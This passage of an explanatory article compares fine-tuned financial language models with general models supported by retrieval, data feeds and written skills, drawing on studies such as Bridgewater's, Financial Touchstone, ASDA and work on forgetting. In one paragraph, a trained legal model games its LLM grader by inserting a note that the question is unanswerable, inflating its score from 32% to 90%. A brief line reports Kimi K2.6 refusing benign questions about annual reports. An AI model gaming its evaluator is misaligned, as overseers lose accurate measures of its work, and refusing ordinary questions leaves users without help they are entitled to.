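The team tested its recipe by removing one part at a time, so the three figures don't add up to a total gain, but they show how much the result depended on the method. Without either the rotation or the clipping, the model would have scored between 72% and 77%, below GPT-5.5 with an expert prompt. A firm with excellent private labels but an ordinary training recipe could easily have paid to train a worse model than the one it could rent.

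### What the 84.7% measures

The labels record the taste of one firm, Bridgewater, which wants a tool that picks out what its own investors would pick out. A fund that specialises in small companies would rate the trained model lower for hiding share listings that Bridgewater's investors skip, but Bridgewater has no reason to care how the tool would do elsewhere.

That reply is convincing for a reading filter, which is meant to save time. But the study measures agreement with the investors and does not show that their choices are good, because it does not link the selected documents to better investments.

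It is also hard to say how much room for improvement remains. If two Bridgewater investors agree on only 90% of documents, 84.7% is close to the best any model could do. The two annotators of the Federal Reserve sentences agreed about that often, even with a written guide. Bridgewater AIA Labs' version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* doesn't report how often its investors agreed or how many documents were in the test. It mentions many other internal tasks with the same pattern but gives no results for them, and outsiders can't rerun tests on private documents.

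Thinking Machines and Bridgewater AIA Labs both benefit from the conclusion, as The Decoder notes in *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. Thinking Machines lists financial judgement among its customers' successes in *One Year of Tinker* (2026), which promotes the training service the team used. Bridgewater AIA Labs tells potential recruits that its data and its investors' feedback are "irreplaceable". These interests don't make the results wrong, but a replication by a team with no commercial interest would be stronger evidence than another success story from either company.

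The comparison is also becoming dated. Its newest frontier model came out in May 2026, and AIA Labs has listed no research post since then that repeats the six tasks with later models. Between February and May, the best frontier score rose by one point, from 77.2% to 78.2%. At that rate, frontier models would reach the investors' 80% around the end of 2026 and the trained model's 84.7% in 2028, though four months is a very short period to extrapolate from. Bridgewater could also repeat its training with a newer open-weight model in the meantime. For a firm that only needs a tool good enough to use, whether a model reaches 80% matters more than which model scores highest.

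A firm can also put labelled examples in a frontier model's prompt, which conveys some judgement without anyone having to explain it. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested this on two sets of documents unrelated to Bridgewater. With five examples, Claude Opus 4.6 came within 3.7 points on one set and 3.3 on the other of a Llama model with only 3 billion weights, fine-tuned for each task. A long prompt can hold hundreds of examples, so this test probably understates what they can do.

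### Learning what journal editors choose

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University, tested the idea of unstated judgement in a setting unrelated to Bridgewater. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, they gave models short research pitches without the methods, results or authors' names. The models had to predict which of four tiers of academic journal had published the work, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

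In management research, eleven frontier models averaged 31.1% accuracy, even when prompted with instructions based on experts' advice. Majority votes among 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Qwen3-4B, about a sixtieth the size of Bridgewater's model, reached 59.2% after fine-tuning on 4,479 pitches. The team repeated the exercise in seven other social sciences, and fine-tuning improved every model in every field. Business and finance was one of the harder fields.

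A journal's rank doesn't directly measure the quality of an idea. The models may have learned which topics and phrases editors at leading journals prefer, and editors may partly judge papers that way too. Either way, the labels contained information that expert instructions had failed to convey, which is the central claim of the Bridgewater study. The training method seems to matter less to that claim. In management, Gong and colleagues got better results from plain fine-tuning on the answers than from reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the opposite of Bridgewater's approach.

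### What other firms found

Several other companies have published useful results, including failures, from training on their own or their customers' data. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects by Scale AI, a company that sells training data and custom models.

Scale trained Qwen3 models for a global insurer whose staff wanted to question its financial databases in ordinary English. The models had to turn each question into a database query. After training on 506 examples written by experts, the best model reached 46.9% accuracy, against 21.9% for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger general model. Confidentiality rules kept the data away from closed frontier models, so nobody knows how those would have done. The best trained model still got more than half of the queries wrong,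 which is far too many for unsupervised use.

The other project, for a law firm, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about long contracts. The model was 83.6% accurate, against 79.6% for GPT-5. The difference was larger on questions that the contract didn't answer. GPT-5 made up an answer to these 49% of the time when it had the whole contract in its prompt, compared with 21% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5's answers made one up 95% of the time, a problem that a firm testing only answerable questions would have missed. The cause may be that only 5% of that model's training questions were unanswerable.

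An early version of the law firm's model also learned to exploit its marking system. Another language model marked its answers, and the firm's model began adding a note to the marker that the question was unanswerable. Its apparent score was 90%. After Chan and colleagues rewrote the marker's instructions to block the trick, the same model scored 32%. This kind of failure is particularly likely in tasks that depend on judgement, because a simple program can't check the answers.

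Backbase, which makes banking software, had more success with unanswerable questions. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes its 12-billion-parameter model, which answers questions from a bank's documents and cites its sources. In 22% of the training examples, the documents did not contain the answer. The trained model replied "I don't know" 12% of the time. Backbase considered the base model's rate of 4.3% unsafe and GPT-4.1's rate of 20.2% too cautious. During seven months at a large US institution, the trained model resolved 7.1 percentage points more customer queries than GPT-4.1, based on a sample of 3,297 interactions (Bacudo, 2026, *Backbase banking AI beats GPT-4.1 in live deployment*). However, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so it was a weak comparison by 2026. The trained model was also slightly worse than the base model at citing its sources.

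The database project by Thinking Machines, which also involved Bridgewater researchers, comes closest to repeating the earlier comparison using newer frontier models. The team trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, to write database queries and tested it on corrected questions from BIRD, a public benchmark. The trained model scored 91.4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s.

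The training data for that project was public, so private knowledge can't explain the result. When the researchers audited about 2,500 of the public training examples, they found at least one error in 61.1% of them, and experts then corrected the set. The public data had lacked correct labels, which any laboratory could pay for. The same team also made the final corrections to the test answers, so its model may have had an advantage in learning the team's conventions. However, Thinking Machines Lab found that the corrected examples also helped another model, Qwen3-235B, on two tests the team had not changed, with gains of 12% and 14% over training on the uncorrected data.

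### InvestLM and the loss of general abilities

An older experiment suggested leaving general data out of a specialised model's tuning altogether. In *InvestLM*, Yang, Tang and Tam (2023) tuned Meta's LLaMA on 1,335 carefully chosen financial examples, including exam questions for investment analysts, textbook exercises and questions about company filings. The version with 65 billion weights beat the untuned LLaMA on eight of nine financial tests, but GPT-4 was the best model on six of the nine.

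The team then added 52,000 general instructions to the training set of a smaller version, with 7 billion weights, and its scores fell on every test. Its F1 score on PhraseBank, the sentiment test on which GPT-4 had beaten BloombergGPT, dropped from 0.74 to 0.42. Its F1 score on identifying forward-looking statements in annual reports dropped from 0.53 to 0.17, below LLaMA's score without any tuning.

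Yang and colleagues concluded that a small set of good financial examples was more useful than a large set of general ones. But the general examples outnumbered the financial ones by 39 to 1, so the small model may have had too little training in finance. The team did not try a more balanced mixture or repeat the test on the larger model. The result is also weak evidence about private knowledge, since most of the financial examples came from textbooks, exams and other published material.

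Later developers have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that training on specialised data makes a model worse at other tasks. Open-FinLLMs' training data, for instance, included general text to limit this forgetting. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and financial information, found that its early LoRA models improved at the tasks it had chosen but got worse at others, according to Lorica. The company has since built a model called Thomson, the subject of The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026). Thomson Reuters now starts from a strong open-weight model, continues pretraining it on the company's own data and then trains it further in several stages.

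In a newer method, the model learns from its own responses with an expert's example as a guide, instead of copying the expert's wording. In a test that Thinking Machines Lab cites, ordinary fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 63.2%, and this method raised it to 70.6%. How much a firm should worry about a model forgetting other skills depends on what else it wants the model to do. Bridgewater can probably tolerate the loss of unrelated skills in a model that filters news, but Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers and accountants who will ask its model about almost anything.

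## The case for a general model surrounded by specialist data and tools

Training stores knowledge in a model's weights, where nobody can read it. A bank can't look up which definition of a ratio the model learned, correct only that definition, or remove one client's documents. People who hold the third position therefore want to keep specialist knowledge outside the model, in searchable documents, licensed data feeds, calculators and written procedures.

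A firm can replace a document on the day a rule changes, and a compliance officer can read a procedure before anyone uses it. Access controls can stop one deal team from seeing another's files. When a better general model comes out, the firm can connect it to the same documents and tools. The argument holds even if specialised training has some value, as long as most specialist work consists of having the right facts and following the right procedure, and a strong general model can do the rest.

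### One question from start to finish

Suppose an analyst asks for a company's adjusted operating margin over three years. The adjusted figure adds back costs that the company treats as one-off, such as restructuring:

adjusted operating margin = (operating profit + excluded costs) / revenue

Here are figures for an invented company, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Operating profit | Excluded costs | Operating margin | Adjusted margin |
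|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 11% |
| 2024 | 2,200 | 176 | 66 | 8% | 11% |
| 2025 | 2,400 | 264 | 24 | 11% | 12% |

The system first retrieves relevant text. It cuts the company's annual reports into passages, and a search model (usually called an embedding model) turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search model converts the question in the same way, and the system puts the closest passages in the general model's prompt. The general model then relies less on memory, which can produce outdated or made-up figures. But the search can miss the right passage. The excluded costs may be in a note hundreds of pages from the income statement, and cutting a table in the wrong place can separate a row of figures from the heading that gives the year.

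Next, the model has to extract the right numbers. This is difficult because companies report even revenue under their own labels, in different units and for different parts of the business, according to *LEDGER* (2026), a test built on 4,999 annual reports. *Is AI ready to revolutionise financial analysis*, from XBRL International, the body behind a standard for machine-readable accounts, criticises AI tools for processing financial information "the hard way". A licensed data feed avoids most misreading because the provider has already put each figure in a labelled field, but the provider may define adjusted profit differently from the company or the analyst.

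The model can write a spreadsheet formula or a short program and leave the arithmetic to the computer. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the answer will still be wrong if the formula is wrong. Mercor (2026) gave frontier models 25 calculations from real financial documents and found that they sometimes applied the wrong operation to the right numbers.

Finally, the system links each figure to its source, so the analyst can check it quickly. Software can do some of this checking. In A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*, a Bloomberg executive describes an automatic test of whether a number in a summary came from the cited source. That test would pass a number that appears in the source but measures the wrong thing, such as one division's profit instead of the whole company's, and a reader may trust the number more because it has a link.

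The answer in this example needs nine figures. If the system found and read each one correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all nine right only about 76% of the time (0.97⁹).

### Finding information and understanding it

Financial Touchstone, a set of questions about annual reports, distinguishes failures to find information from failures to understand it. Jan Spörer built the first version, which had 2,878 question-answer pairs on 480 reports, and tested eleven models on it. The University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91.6% of questions correctly, compared with 82.8% for people, and that two-thirds of all errors came from failing to find the information.

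In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) extended the test to twenty models and 2,967 questions about 495 reports. Six questions about each report cover topics such as revenue, cash flow and business segments. Every model received the same five passages, each about 1,000 tokens long.

The search failed to return enough information for 575 questions. Across all twenty models, average accuracy was 77.9% when the search worked and 12.0% when it didn't, or about 65% overall. Perfect search would raise the average model's score by about 13 points, if the questions where search failed were no harder than the others. Switching to the most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same search would raise the score by about 9 points, to 74%. This supports Spörer's view that better search offers more room for improvement than a better model. But the questions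 where search failed probably are harder, so the difference between the two gains may be smaller.

Claude's published score of 88.4% is higher than the human score of 82.8%, but it leaves out the questions on which search failed. The human score includes the work of finding the answer. With the failed searches counted, Claude scores 74%, well below the human score. Spörer's annotators had several weeks and no time pressure, so analysts on a deadline might do worse.

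The exact scores depend heavily on the marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 76.6% in the new version, after Spörer rewrote the questions and tightened the marking rules. Claude models marked all the answers, and two Claude models came first and second, so the marking may have favoured them. Spörer left out finance-specific models, arguing that they no longer match large general ones, so the study can't show whether financial training would have reduced the errors of understanding.

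Some of those errors are hard to fix with better search. Only two of the twenty models correctly listed Unilever's business segments for 2021. The passages contained both the company's three reporting segments and its five areas for strategic growth, and most models confused them. The marking scheme counted the five growth areas as the correct answer, though an accountant might well dispute that. A firm could resolve the ambiguity with a sentence in its instructions, but only if somebody had noticed it.

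More elaborate search can also add errors. In a follow-up study, Spörer and two colleagues used GraphRAG, a method in which a language model turns each report into a map of linked facts and summarises groups of related facts. According to the University of St. Gallen, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but also raised its rate of invented information by 6.1 points. For many uses, the increase in invented information would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

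A firm could instead skip the search and give the model the whole report. The reports in the test average about 168,000 tokens, and some models accept more than a million, so three years of one company's reports would fit. A comparison with ten competitors over the same period would take more than five million tokens. Spörer also warns that models can overlook a detail in a very long prompt.

Even the service a firm uses to access a model can affect which questions the model answers. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions, including six about Nintendo, when Spörer used its developer's service. It answered all 20 when he sent identical requests through another company.

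### Search models trained on finance

Finance-trained search models seem to do better than general ones on financial text. *FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) compared 15 search models on 64 financial datasets in English and Chinese, and the models adapted to finance consistently outperformed their general counterparts. Tang and Yang made one of the models, Fin-E5, by training a general search model on synthetic financial questions and documents. They also found that a model's score on general tests was a poor guide to its score on financial ones.

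However, counting shared words beat every embedding model tested at judging whether two pieces of financial text meant similar things. Tang and Yang point out that financial documents are full of standard disclaimers, which make texts about very different businesses look alike.

*FinBERT2* (2025) reports the same advantage for a much smaller search model, Fin-Retriever. It beat OpenAI's search models on financial documents but trailed the best of them on general documents, scoring 0.752 against 0.781 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Generative AI Enhanced Financial Risk Management Information Retrieval* (2025), a model trained on risk-management text also outperformed general ones, but it only tied with Voyage-Finance-2, a commercial search model for finance that put a correct passage in its first five results 88% of the time. A firm may therefore be able to buy a finance-trained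 search model instead of training its own.

All three teams tested models they had built themselves, and better search scores don't guarantee better final answers. Still, Financial Touchstone used a small general search model from OpenAI, and search was its weakest part. If these results hold up, the third position should be amended to say that a general model may be enough to write the answer, but a small specialised model should find the documents.

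### Turning mistakes into written skills

Documents supply facts, but a model can also fail by choosing the wrong method. *ASDA* (Automated Skill Distillation and Adaptation), by Yim, Tan and colleagues (March 2026), describes a way to turn such failures into written instructions, called skills, without changing the model's weights.

A "student" model first attempts a set of questions with known answers. For each mistake, a stronger "teacher" model compares the student's reasoning with the right answer and records the area of finance, the type of error and its cause. In one example, the student applied each period's forward interest rate separately instead of compounding the rates. The teacher groups similar mistakes and writes a file for each group that explains when to use it, lists steps to follow and includes a worked example or code. For each new question, the student chooses the relevant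 files from an index and the system adds them to the student's prompt.

The first set of skills makes the student get some questions wrong that it used to get right. The system therefore runs every training question with and without the skills, works out which skill file helped or harmed each answer, and has the teacher revise the files. It keeps a revision only if the student then passes an accuracy check.

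The team tested ASDA on FAMMA, a collection of questions from finance textbooks and professional exams. They used 826 English questions to write the skills and 552 others to test them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the teacher, and two smaller Claude models were the students.

| Student | Questions | No skills | First skills | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | Arithmetic | 41.0% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
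| Haiku 3.5 | Other | 49.2% | 52.0% | 55.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Arithmetic | 64.7% | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Other | 57.1% | 56.4% | 58.7% |

The 17.3-point gain on arithmetic is large, and two rival methods of improving prompts added only 1.3 and 3.3 points. The larger gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the team reported the best round of revision and a third round brought the score back down to 54.3%. The newer student model gained much less, and its 1.6-point improvement on the other questions amounts to four answers out of 252.

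Skills were also less portable between models than proponents of the third position would like. When Yim and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 the skills written for Haiku 3.5, its arithmetic score fell by 2.3 points, whereas the first set written for Haiku 4.5 itself had raised it by 5. The older model's skills corrected mistakes that the newer one mostly didn't make. Writing a first set cost less than $12 for each type of question, and two rounds of revision added $89 to $135, so a firm can afford to repeat the process for every new model. Only the set of questions and answers carries over from one model to the next, as it would if the firm retrained a model instead.

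A stronger general model may make many of these skills unnecessary. Yim and colleagues excluded models that reason at length before answering. In earlier research, such models scored 67% to 76% on FAMMA without any skills. That research used a different selection of questions, but the scores suggest that a firm using Haiku 3.5 could have gained more by changing models than by adding skills. The study shows that skills can help, but the team didn't compare ASDA with fine-tuning on the same questions, so it doesn't show that skills can replace training.

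Badly matched skills can waste effort or do harm. Yim and colleagues cite a test of 49 public skills for software engineering, of which 39 made no measurable difference and three made results worse. In their own study, new mistakes most often occurred because the student model followed a procedure the question didn't need and abandoned a correct answer.

### What the companies sell

OpenAI, Anthropic and Bloomberg all sell products that combine a general model with specialist data and tools. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that runs on the general model GPT-6 Astra. The specialisation is mostly in the data and tools around the model. OpenAI stores and indexes data from providers such as PitchBook and Daloopa, connects to a bank's existing subscriptions, and lets the bank add its own templates for spreadsheets and presentations. Users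 can trace a figure to the table or passage it came from. For example, they can see which costs a company excluded from its adjusted profit and decide whether to use that figure in a valuation.

Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* introduced ten templates in May 2026 for jobs such as building a valuation model, checking a new client's identity and closing the monthly accounts. Each template combines written skills, connections to data, and additional Claude models that handle parts of the job. Anthropic recommended using them with its general model, Claude Opus 4.7. A firm can rewrite the skills to match its policies, and its compliance staff can inspect a log of every tool the system used. An earlier release, *Advancing Claude for Financial Services*, offered skills and data connections with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic has already changed the model while keeping the same design.

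Bloomberg's ASKB answers questions inside the Bloomberg Terminal, the data service many traders and analysts use. It became generally available in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *De volgende evolutie van ASKB* (2026). Users can add their own chats, worksheets and files (Bloomberg, *The Next Evolution of ASKB*, 2026). Wayne Barlow, who runs the Terminal's products, told A-Team Insight that Bloomberg combines commercial models, open-weight models and small custom models it builds itself, but he didn't name the commercial ones. He also said that none of Bloomberg's products uses BloombergGPT.

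Bloomberg's choice is good evidence against building one large financial model, since few companies have more financial text or more reason to make such a model work. But the company still trains small models for particular jobs, partly because they respond faster. It doesn't publish accuracy figures for ASKB, so outsiders can't tell how well the combination works.

The general models in these products may not be purely general either. OpenAI plans to train its models further to find and interpret the data it has licensed. InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents* (2026) quotes an interview in which Anthropic's head of product for financial services said the company had already used reinforcement learning on financial topics, without client data. Neither company has published a comparison of its model with and without the financial training, so a bank that gets good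 results can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the data and tools rather than the training.

### Judgement that nobody has written down

The main objection is that a system can only retrieve what somebody has recorded, and even Bridgewater's detailed instructions didn't capture all of its investors' judgement. Yim and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect written skills to be better suited to work with codified procedures, such as credit assessment, than to work that relies on unstated judgement, such as fraud investigation.

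The best reply is that the expert doesn't have to explain anything, because ASDA needs only questions and correct answers, and a model writes the explanation. Haiku 3.5 didn't need a stronger model to improve. By analysing its own mistakes, it gained 6.3 points on arithmetic, 73% of what it gained from Sonnet's first set of skills. A lender's past decisions could serve as the correct answers, and the expert could inspect the resulting rules and strike out any that were wrong or unlawful.

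However, FAMMA's questions come from textbooks and exams, and the methods for answering them are published. Haiku 3.5 had probably seen most of those methods in training and needed only a reminder of when to use them. By contrast, a model would have to infer a lender's private reasons from her decisions alone. If she weighs twenty small signals at once, a page of rules may leave out much of what she knows, while fine-tuning can adjust millions of weights to fit her decisions. Automatic prompt improvement didn't help at Bridgewater, which is some evidence that the reply fails on work of this kind.

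A firm with labelled decisions can test this by having a model write skills from some of them, fine-tuning an open-weight model on the same ones, and comparing the two methods on decisions it has held back.

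## Does finance training still improve a strong general model?

A firm that trains an open-weight model on financial material needs to compare it with the original model to find out what the training added. Other models also differ in size, age and general training, and these differences often affect results much more than the finance training does.

### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

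*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a test in which a model reads a financial document, usually in Chinese, and has to find the sentences that contain errors and name the type of each error. Some errors are simple mistakes, such as a date of 31 April. Finding others requires financial knowledge or comparing distant passages, for example when the text claims 10.9% growth but a later table gives 5.7%. The researchers used GPT-4o to insert 4,123 errors into 973 documents, and experts checked the errors.

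Two of the models were finance models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | Kind | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | Finance, from Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 9.9 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | Finance, from Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | General | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | General | 40.0 |
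| GPT-4o | General | 48.3 |
| People | – | 63.6 |

DianJin's finance training looks impressive beside GPT-3.5 Turbo and useless beside Qwen3-8B. The gap between DianJin and Qwen3-8B has two parts:

15.8 − 40.0 = (15.8 − 9.9) + (9.9 − 40.0) = 5.9 − 30.1 = −24.2

The first bracket is the effect of the extra training, a gain of about six points. The second is the difference between an older general model and a newer one. A bank choosing between DianJin and Qwen3-8B should care about the total, but only the first bracket is evidence of whether finance training works. That effect also varies with the training, since Fin-R1 started from the same base model and scored lower than it.

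Most of Qwen3-8B's lead comes from reasoning at length before answering. Turning this reasoning on added almost 23 points, nearly four times DianJin's gain from training. A same-base comparison can therefore also mislead if the base model isn't run at its best settings.

Training on the task itself helped far more than general finance training. When He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on documents with planted errors, its score for finding such errors rose from 43.2 to 53.9, higher than GPT-4o's. Its scores on other financial tasks rose or fell by about two points at most. But the same automatic process planted the errors in both the training and test documents. The model may therefore have learned patterns in GPT-4o's errors as well as how to check a report, and accountants probably make different errors.

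### When fine-tuning on finance lowers a finance score

Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*. They trained much newer models and tested them on *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,993 questions. The questions imitate the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams for investment professionals and cover derivatives, chart-based trading and Russian-language olympiad economics.

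FINESSE-Bench distinguishes between models that score about the same on older tests. On three older public tests, including FinQA, Qwen3-8B and a 235-billion-weight model from the same family differed by less than two points, but on the exam-style questions the larger model led by 15 points. Fin-R1 slightly beat Qwen3-8B on the older tests, at 85.7% against 85.1%, but trailed it by 12 points on the exam-style questions.

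Hayrapetyan and colleagues assembled their training data from three sources. A language model wrote questions based on CFA textbooks and exam guides, and a stronger model answered a selection of them with its reasoning written out. The team checked these answers and kept about 32,000. It also took 44,652 long worked solutions from a general collection of 20 million, and 4,475 examples from a public set of financial instructions. Small classifiers removed questions that were unrelated to finance or referred to a missing table.

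The team then fine-tuned each starting model using one or both of two methods. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the worked answers. Self-distilled fine-tuning also penalised it for moving away from its original outputs. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly out of 778, with 664 from six of the FINESSE-Bench sets and 114 from FinQA.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distilled fine-tuning |
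|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.2 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 77.5 | 73.5 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.2 | – | 85.2 |

Qwen3.5-4B answered about 25 fewer finance questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning on finance, but about 22 more after self-distillation. The largest model answered only eight more correctly after self-distillation, a gain that could easily be chance. The team didn't report ordinary fine-tuning of that model, so it is unclear whether its score would also have fallen.

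The losses are easier to trust than the gains. All five members of the team had helped to build FINESSE-Bench, and its developers did not fully record the public sources of its questions. Some questions may resemble passages in the exam guides used for training, and the team describes no check for this. Any overlap would have raised the trained models' scores, yet ordinary fine-tuning still lowered them. The team also published results from only some of its runs, and none from tests outside finance. A firm that also wanted a self-distilled model to write code or emails would have to test those abilities itself.

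### Why a model forgets

A model stores all its knowledge in the same weights, so training that adds one fact can disturb another. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using simple questions such as the capital of a country. They sorted the questions into those a small Qwen model reliably got right and those it never got right, then trained it on 8,000 of each.

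The model first learned the question format, and its accuracy on other facts it already knew reached 93%. As it began to learn the unfamiliar facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. It didn't fall when the training set contained only familiar facts, so learning new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

The team then tested which kinds of new facts cause forgetting. After learning that the invented city Bergadena was in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. New facts seem to interfere mainly with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. Finance may be especially prone to this interference because many funds, share classes and accounting measures have nearly identical names, though the experiment included none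 of these.

Hayrapetyan and colleagues adopted the remedy from this work. They kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained the new one to minimise:

loss = 0.8 × (drift from the frozen copy's outputs) + 0.2 × (error on the new answers)

Suppose the next word in a worked answer is "coupon". The frozen copy gives "yield" a probability of 70%, "coupon" 20% and all other words 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes "coupon" towards 100%. If the drift term has the form that Kaplan and colleagues use, with the temperature of 1 that the finance team chose, the combined loss is lowest at a weighted average of the old outputs and the new answer:

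"coupon": 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 100% = 36%

"yield": 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 0% = 56%

"Yield" is still the model's most probable word. At these weights, the new word overtakes the old one only if the original model rated the old word less than 25 percentage points more probable. The method should therefore work best where the correct word was already close to the top, and it may limit learning where the original model gave a wrong word a much higher probability. That would fit the modest gains on FINESSE-Bench.

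Kaplan and colleagues cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 by using a weight of 1 on each term, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, did not come close to this result. When they trained only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, the model learned the question format and kept its old facts but learned almost no new ones. That might suit a firm that only wants a house style. They tested small models that don't reason before answering, so the results may not apply to larger models that do.

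Another remedy is to average the weights of the trained and original models. Hayrapetyan and colleagues did this with a Qwen3.5-4B that had scored 73.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The averaged model scored 76.1%, slightly above the original. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers also avoided a loss, and added three points to each of two older Qwen models' scores.

Finance training can also do damage that exam scores miss. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an old general model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing and then asked it to summarise financial passages. The share of summaries with an invented sum of money rose from 5.4% to 82.5%. Further training on financial questions and calculations raised it to 90.8% (the abstract gives 98%). The trained models repeatedly inserted figures such as "USD 3.3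 billion" into summaries of unrelated passages. They had learned to include large numbers in financial summaries without taking them from the document. One small synthetic training set can't show that finance training usually leads to invented figures, but a bank should check for them before it uses a fine-tuned model for client reports.

### Forgetting on a larger scale

Continued pretraining can use far more text than fine-tuning and do more damage to a model's general abilities. In *SPEAR-MM* (2025), Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues at the US bank Capital One trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 billion tokens of internal business documents. The model kept an average of 69.7% of its original performance across seven general tests. It kept about half of its ability to follow instructions and a third of its score on hard mathematics.

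The bank's model improved greatly at factual questions about the bank's own material but hardly at all at open questions that required reasoning. It also became much worse at summaries when the prompt contained no example. *BizCompass* (2026) reports similarly uneven results after fine-tuning on financial instructions, with large gains on multiple-choice questions and marginal gains on questions about tables. Both results suggest that this kind of training improves a model's knowledge of facts more than its ability to analyse them.

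To repair the model, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues took the parts of the network that the training had changed most and moved a share of them back towards their original values. The strongest version kept 91.2% of the original general performance and about 80% of the gain on factual questions. The bank could choose how much to restore without training the model again. The size of the gains is hard to interpret. The team reports them in percentage points, but the 90-point fall it lists for summaries is hardly possible on the scale it used, so some figures may be relative changes. The team also tested only one base model.

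Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, found no such damage after training two smaller Llama models on US company filings. Ponnock measured loss, which is the average of −ln p across the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss means better predictions. Loss on unseen filings fell fastest over the first 200 million tokens of training and began to flatten at about 250 million, while loss on Wikipedia text barely changed.

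The two results conflict less than they appear to. Capital One used 1,250 times as much text as Ponnock, who used 400 million tokens. A model that predicts Wikipedia text as well as before may still have become worse at mathematics or following instructions. Similarly, lower loss on filings doesn't show that a model would answer an analyst's questions better, because filings are full of standard phrases that are easy to learn. Ponnock projects that models of up to 70 billion weights could also benefit, but this extrapolates from models with one and three billion.

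A flat average can also hide changes in both directions. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) counts the questions a model newly gets right and those it newly gets wrong, so that:

net gain = answers acquired − answers forgotten

Both numbers rose with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The net gain was largest at moderate rates, and forgetting matched or exceeded learning at the highest ones. A bank that sees no change in its average score should still check which answers changed, because an error about capital rules may matter more than ten new correct answers about company history.

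### Learning the format or learning the task

Fine-tuned models often gain points just by answering in the format the marking program requires. Khaybullina (2026) measured this effect separately in *FinVector-Market-4B*. She fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA for about half an hour on one chip, using questions about company reports, calculations, central bank statements and invented market scenarios. The model had to answer in JSON, a strict format that other software can read.

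She then tested the original and trained models with and without a description of the required format in the prompt. None of the original model's 600 answers was valid JSON without the description, but 91.3% were valid when the prompt included it. A developer who had compared the two models without the description would have credited the training with an improvement in formatting that a few lines of prompt could produce.

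The trained model was still clearly better when both had the description.

| Task | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right tool | 100% | 100% |
| Tone of central bank statements | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Questions from company reports (FinQA) | 14.7% | 40.0% |
| Writing a correct calculation | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| Direction of each asset in a scenario | 20.1% | 89.5% |

Khaybullina checked her own test and found that it overstated some of these gains. Half of the labels in the scenario task were the word "conditional", a convention the original model never guessed and the trained model always followed. On the remaining labels, the original model scored 40.3% and the trained model 78.9%. Of the 75 FinQA questions, 53 came from annual filings that also appeared in the training data. On the other 22, the original model got two right and the trained model got eight. The improvement on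 FinQA is probably real, but 22 questions are too few to estimate its size.

A bigger problem with the FinQA result is that the model was tested without reasoning before it answered, and its answers had to match the reference exactly. Letting the original model reason might well have helped more than the training did. In Stanishevskii and colleagues' tests, which allowed reasoning and had another model mark the answers, the general Qwen3.5-9B scored 76.8% on FinQA, although the questions and marking were different and that model is about twice the size. The gains from training are still real for a firm that needs very fast answers in a fixed format, because switching reasoning off makes sense there.

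### Whether the gains shrink as base models improve

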